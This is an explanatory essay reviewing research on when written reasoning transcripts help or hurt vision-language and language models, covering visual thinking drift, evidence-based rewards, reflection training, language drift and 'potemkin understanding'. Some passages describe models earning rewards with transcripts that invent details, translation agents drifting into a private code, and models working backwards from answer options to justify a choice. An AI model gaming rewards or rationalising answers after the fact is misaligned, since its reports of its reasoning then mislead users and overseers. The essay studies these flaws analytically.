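The first line is false, but the rest of the reasoning follows from it. If the person had plugged the hairdryer in during the video, being unplugged at the start couldn't explain why it failed later, which would leave only the second option. Without the false line, the first option is the better answer. Someone who read the transcript without watching the video would find nothing wrong.

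In another case, a video shows a hand holding a sheet of paper flat and then bending it, and the question is whether the action is bending or straightening. Qwen2.5-VL wrote that the paper appeared to be bent and that the hand seemed about to straighten it. The paper is bent at the end of the video, but the model left out the beginning, which decides the answer.

Luo and colleagues call this "visual thinking drift". They compared direct answers with answers given after a transcript on ten sets of video questions. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL did worse with a transcript on eight of the ten, including a general test where its score fell from 59.2% to 54.7%. Transcripts helped with counting movements but hurt on questions viewers can answer at a glance, such as whether the scene changes.

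OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much stronger model, did better with a transcript on seven of the ten sets. Its score on questions about the layout of rooms and objects rose from 27.8% to 45.3%. But it still answered many questions correctly only without a transcript. Writing a transcript therefore doesn't always make a model stray from what the video shows, and the average loss in small models may not occur in large ones.

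Luo and colleagues explain the drift by treating the score of each possible next word as a sum of two terms, one for how well the word fits the text so far and one for how well it fits the video. They argue that the text term is far larger and the video counts for less and less as the transcript grows. Once the model has written that someone plugs in the hairdryer, a sentence about unplugging it fits the text very well, and the model has no separate step for rechecking the video. The sum is a simplification, because a real model mixes text and video at every layer.

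They also point out that small errors accumulate. If each step is right with probability 1 − *ε*, all *T* steps are right with probability (1 − *ε*)*ᵀ*. At a 2% error rate, that is about 90% for 5 steps and 55% for 30.

That calculation would apply equally to mathematics, where transcripts usually help. They probably help there because a model needs written intermediate results to do a long calculation, and these are worth some risk of error. It doesn't need them to judge whether the scene changes, so each extra sentence only adds a chance of error.

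### Rewards for citing the evidence

If models drift because nothing in training checks their descriptions, one remedy is to reward accurate descriptions. Luo and colleagues gave a large model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, each training video with its question and correct answer, and had it list the visible details that supported the answer. During reinforcement learning, a second large model compared each transcript with this list. A transcript that used the listed evidence earned an extra reward of 0.3, but only if its answer was correct.

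Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question. A correct answer earns 1, or 1.3 if it cites the evidence, and a wrong answer earns 0. Two attempts are correct and cite the evidence, two are correct but don't, and four are wrong, so the average reward is 0.575. Training weights each attempt by its reward minus this average, divided by the standard deviation of about 0.58. The weights are +1.24 for the correct attempts that cite the evidence, +0.73 for the other correct ones and −0.98 for the wrong ones.

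The extra reward matters most when all eight attempts are correct. A reward for answers alone would score them equally, so training would not favour any of them. With the bonus, training still favours the transcripts that describe the video.

The resulting model, Video-VER, beat its base model by 4 percentage points on average when both wrote transcripts, and by 9 points on a test for invented details. But the base model scored higher on most of these tests when it answered without a transcript. Video-VER's average gain over those direct answers is about 1.7 points, so more than half of the 4-point gain only recovers what the base model lost by reasoning in words.

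The table also includes Video-R1, which other researchers trained from the same base model without the evidence reward. Luo and colleagues used Video-R1's example transcripts in the first stage of training their own model.

| Questions about | Base model, direct answer | Base model, with transcript | Video-R1 | Video-VER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos in general (Video-MME) | 59.2% | 54.7% | 59.3% | 59.3% |
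| Order of events (TVBench) | 52.2% | 49.9% | 52.4% | 52.8% |
| Spatial layout (VSI-Bench) | 32.3% | 31.4% | 35.8% | 34.6% |
| Invented details (VideoHallucer) | 51.8% | 44.1% | 44.2% | 53.1% |
| Invented events (EventHallusion) | 64.5% | 67.3% | 51.4% | 70.0% |

Video-VER and Video-R1 perform about the same on the first three tests, but Video-VER does much better on the two tests for made-up content, where we would expect an evidence reward to help. The two models' reinforcement learning also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

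The model that awards the bonus checks transcripts against a list of details written by another model, not against the video. A transcript can therefore get the bonus by mentioning one listed detail, even if its other details are invented. That one detail may itself be a guess: if the question is about cooking, the video probably shows a bowl. Luo and colleagues reply that errors in the list usually just cause a transcript to miss the bonus.

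### Looking at the picture again

Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reflect to Inform* that Qwen2.5-VL's attention to the image faded as it wrote, but that a suitable prompt could restore it late in a transcript. They trained models with the aim of making them look back at the image regularly.

The model attempted each training question eight times, and the researchers discarded questions it never got right. For the rest, they gave the model the image, the question and its own earlier reasoning, and asked it to write a "reflection" reporting visual details it had missed or misread. They kept the results that ended in a correct answer and fine-tuned the model on them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using one reward for correct answers and another for reflections that added visual information.

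In one example, the model is asked the colour of a dustpan. Its attention is first scattered over the background, and it names a colour that merely sounds plausible. In the reflection passage, its attention moves to the dustpan and it corrects the answer.

On V\*-Bench, a test of small details in large pictures, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 83.8%. It rose from 83.7% to 88.8% on questions about charts, and by 3 to 4 points on two tests of visual mathematics. These gains are larger than Video-VER's gains over direct answers, but the training included about 20,000 questions from a dataset associated with V\*-Bench, so practice with similar questions may explain part of the V\*-Bench gain. Here, too, the model that scored the reflections couldn't see the image and judged only from the text whether a reflection contained something new.

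Other developers give the model tools to crop or enlarge part of a picture and receive the result as new input. OpenAI's o3 can do this while it reasons. A crop adds new visual tokens late in the transcript, so the model no longer depends on the ones it received before it started writing. The crop can also show details that were too small in the original.

Among models of about 7 billion parameters, tools weren't clearly better than reflection. The tool-using models Thyme and DeepEyesV2 scored 82.2% and 81.8% on V\*-Bench, slightly below Lv and colleagues' model, though DeepEyesV2 scored slightly higher than that model on one of the mathematics tests. A much larger model may gain more from a crop because it may be better at choosing where to look. Whatever its size, a model can still write something that the new view contradicts.

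### A child called "punk"

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, tested which kinds of constraint keep words tied to their meaning. They used two small models that had already learned to translate. One translated French sentences into English, and the other translated that English into German. They then trained the two together to make the final German match a human translation, with no reward for the English in between.

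The sentences were captions of photographs, so the researchers had a human English version of each and could measure how far the team's English had moved away from it. They used BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many words and phrases it shares with a human one.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Reward for the German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
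| Plus a reward for fluent English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Plus rewards for fluent English and for matching the photograph | 23.7 | 27.9 |

When the models were rewarded only for the German, the translations improved but the English became garbled. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first model wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by "table" several more times. The second model still produced a German sentence about an older man in black. In one run, the models came to use "punk" for a child. The first model used it in 15 of the 35 captions whose human version contained "child", although no training text had linked the two words.

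To make the English fluent, Lee and colleagues added a reward for sentences that a separate language model scored as highly probable. The caption about the old man became "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", which is nearly normal English but leaves out the colour. The German version also lost the colour.

Fluency was not enough because the language model scored the English without access to the French or the photograph. "A punk is sitting on a rock" is about as good an English sentence as "A child is sitting on a rock". Once the second model has learned to translate "punk" as *Kind*, the German for "child", the reward for the German doesn't distinguish between them either. A sentence can therefore earn both rewards in full and still misdescribe the scene. Lee and colleagues give an extreme case in which the two translation models both use "democracy is a political system" to mean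 two elephants and a lion.

The third reward came from a model that had learned from human captions which sentences go with which photographs. For a photograph of a child, it scores "child" higher than "punk". The model stayed fixed during the joint training, so its scores couldn't shift to fit the two translators' code. With this reward added, the caption correctly mentioned a black jacket, and the researchers found no more cases like "punk".

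Fluency accounts for most of the recovery in BLEU score, about 9 points against 2 for the photographs. The photographs probably contribute more than that, since replacing "child" with "punk" counts as only one wrong word in a caption. But neither constraint works well alone. With the photographs and no reward for fluency, the English score was only 14.2.

Today's KL penalties can fail in the same way. Rewarding captions for matching their photographs avoids this, but a transcript about intent or probability has no photograph to match.

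### Defining a rhyme without producing one

Words can also be tested on cases that involve no picture. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that can define a concept can also apply it. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then fills a gap in such a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. When asked whether the words rhyme, it correctly says they don't.

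Teachers can't test a student on every possible haiku, so they ask a few questions that a person could answer correctly only by understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. Formally, an interpretation *f* of a concept assigns each example *x* the value 1 if it counts as an instance and 0 if it doesn't, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of examples for which any human interpretation that matches *f*\* on all of them is correct. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets the whole keystone right but its interpretation differs from *f*\* on some other example. The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

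The main test used a definition as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to judge whether examples fit a concept, produce examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The table shows how often they failed on concepts they had defined correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rate for judging examples, so that guessing gives 1 instead of 0.5, but the table gives the original rate.

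| Model | Misjudged an example (guessing: 50%) | Failed to produce one | Failed to edit one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |

These failure rates are high for models that had just given a correct definition, but it is less clear that they reveal a kind of misunderstanding that people never have. Feynman's students in Brazil and Campbell's trained disputant could also define terms that they couldn't apply, so a correct definition is not reliable evidence of understanding in people either. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly. They relied on examples of mistakes they judged no such person would make.

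They did test requiring a model to classify several examples correctly, too, before it counted as having passed the keystone. Later performance was only modestly better. But they then counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten further questions right, and a model that is right 90% of the time would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

A related problem is that the formal definition assumes a person who passes the keystone has the correct interpretation. If that person later misjudges a haiku, the error must therefore be a slip, while the same error from a model counts as evidence of misunderstanding. To tell a slip from a misunderstanding, a researcher would have to check whether the model repeats the error on similar cases or makes it only occasionally.

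In a further test, each model produced an instance or a non-instance of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an instance. The two answers conflicted 32% of the time for GPT-4o and 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, the figure was 2% or less. Some models therefore applied their concepts quite consistently, even if not always correctly, so the GPT-4o rhyme is not typical of all models.

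In the last test, models wrote and answered new questions related to ones they had got right, and then graded their own answers. They gave about 31% of the answers the wrong grade, and o3-mini did no better than average. One question was how two people are related if the father of one and the mother of the other had grandfathers who were brothers. Claude correctly answered "third cousins" and then marked the answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues count any disagreement between a model's answer and its grade as misunderstanding, though here the model may know what a third cousin is and have miscounted the generations.

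All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates describe an earlier generation. The method is still useful because it tests whether a model can apply a word to cases, and doesn't take a fluent definition as proof of understanding. The colleague who asked the manager which of two past mergers had synergy was using the same method.

### Tasks where a transcript makes models worse

People sometimes do worse when they put what they know into words, as when witnesses describe a robber's face. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave language models six tasks on which psychologists had found this effect. The models answered either directly or after reasoning step by step.

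In one task, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules about which letters could follow which, and had to decide whether a new string followed the same rules. In another, it saw a photograph of a face and had to find the same person among five others. In a third, it learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups, repeating the list until it got them all right. One feature predicted the group for eight of the ten vehicles, but each vehicle also had its own colour, so the model could memorise each colour's group instead.

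| Task | Model | Direct answer | With transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, share correct | GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Faces, share correct | GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Vehicles, rounds needed | GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |

The most quoted result, a drop of 36 percentage points on the letter strings, compares two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons first, got 57.7% of a sample right, and GPT-4o answering directly got 94%. Most of the difference seems to come from the reasoning, because GPT-4o fell to about 63% when it reasoned step by step.

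The face task differs from the witness experiments in that a witness describes a face from memory, while the model still has the photograph in its input. The six photographs all showed people of the same race, gender, age group and eye colour, with hair of the same length, colour and type. A transcript that listed these features would be true and clear, but it would fit all five candidates equally well, so the model does worse if it relies on the list instead of the photographs.

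The vehicle task shows the same problem with written cases. After the first round, the model's input contained the correct group for every vehicle. When GPT-4o answered directly, it used this record and classified every vehicle correctly by the second or third round. When it reasoned step by step, its score stayed at about eight out of ten, which is what it would get by following the general rule. Liu, Geng and colleagues conclude that reasoning in words biased the model towards the rule and away from the recorded answers.

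On the other three tasks, they expected no such loss, because models lack the human limits involved, such as a short memory. GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting contradictions rose from 53% to 94% on one set of sentences. The preprint reports no negative effects on these tasks, but its tables show some, such as a fall from 73% to 68% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same sentences. In the version published in 2025, Liu, Geng and colleagues call the effects "mixed". Slides on the work compare its 50 results with 378 from an earlier survey of step-by-step reasoning, and report that tasks chosen from psychology produce significantly more failures, and larger ones. Psychology is therefore a good guide to where transcripts may reduce accuracy, though it didn't predict every result.

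Newer models still sometimes do worse when they write a transcript. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests them on the letters in words and strings, such as whether a string is a palindrome. Given one worked example, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B did better with its transcript switched off, while Google's Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. But DeepSeek-R1-32B, which always writes a transcript, got more than 99% right on two of the SyntaxBench tasks. *BrainBench* (2026), which uses trick questions about everyday life, reports that longer reasoning helps when a model has to work out what someone meant, but hurts on some physics questions where its first answer was right. These tests don't repeat the six tasks, so they don't show whether a current model would still get stuck on the ten vehicles.

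*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, finds that in many studies accuracy rises as transcripts lengthen and then falls. Length may not be the cause, because models tend to write more on questions they find hard, so experiments that limit length are more informative. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), limiting length reduced errors on questions about what other people believe. Some models had also been working backwards from the multiple-choice options to justify one of them. They did better when they had to reach their own answer before comparing it with the options.
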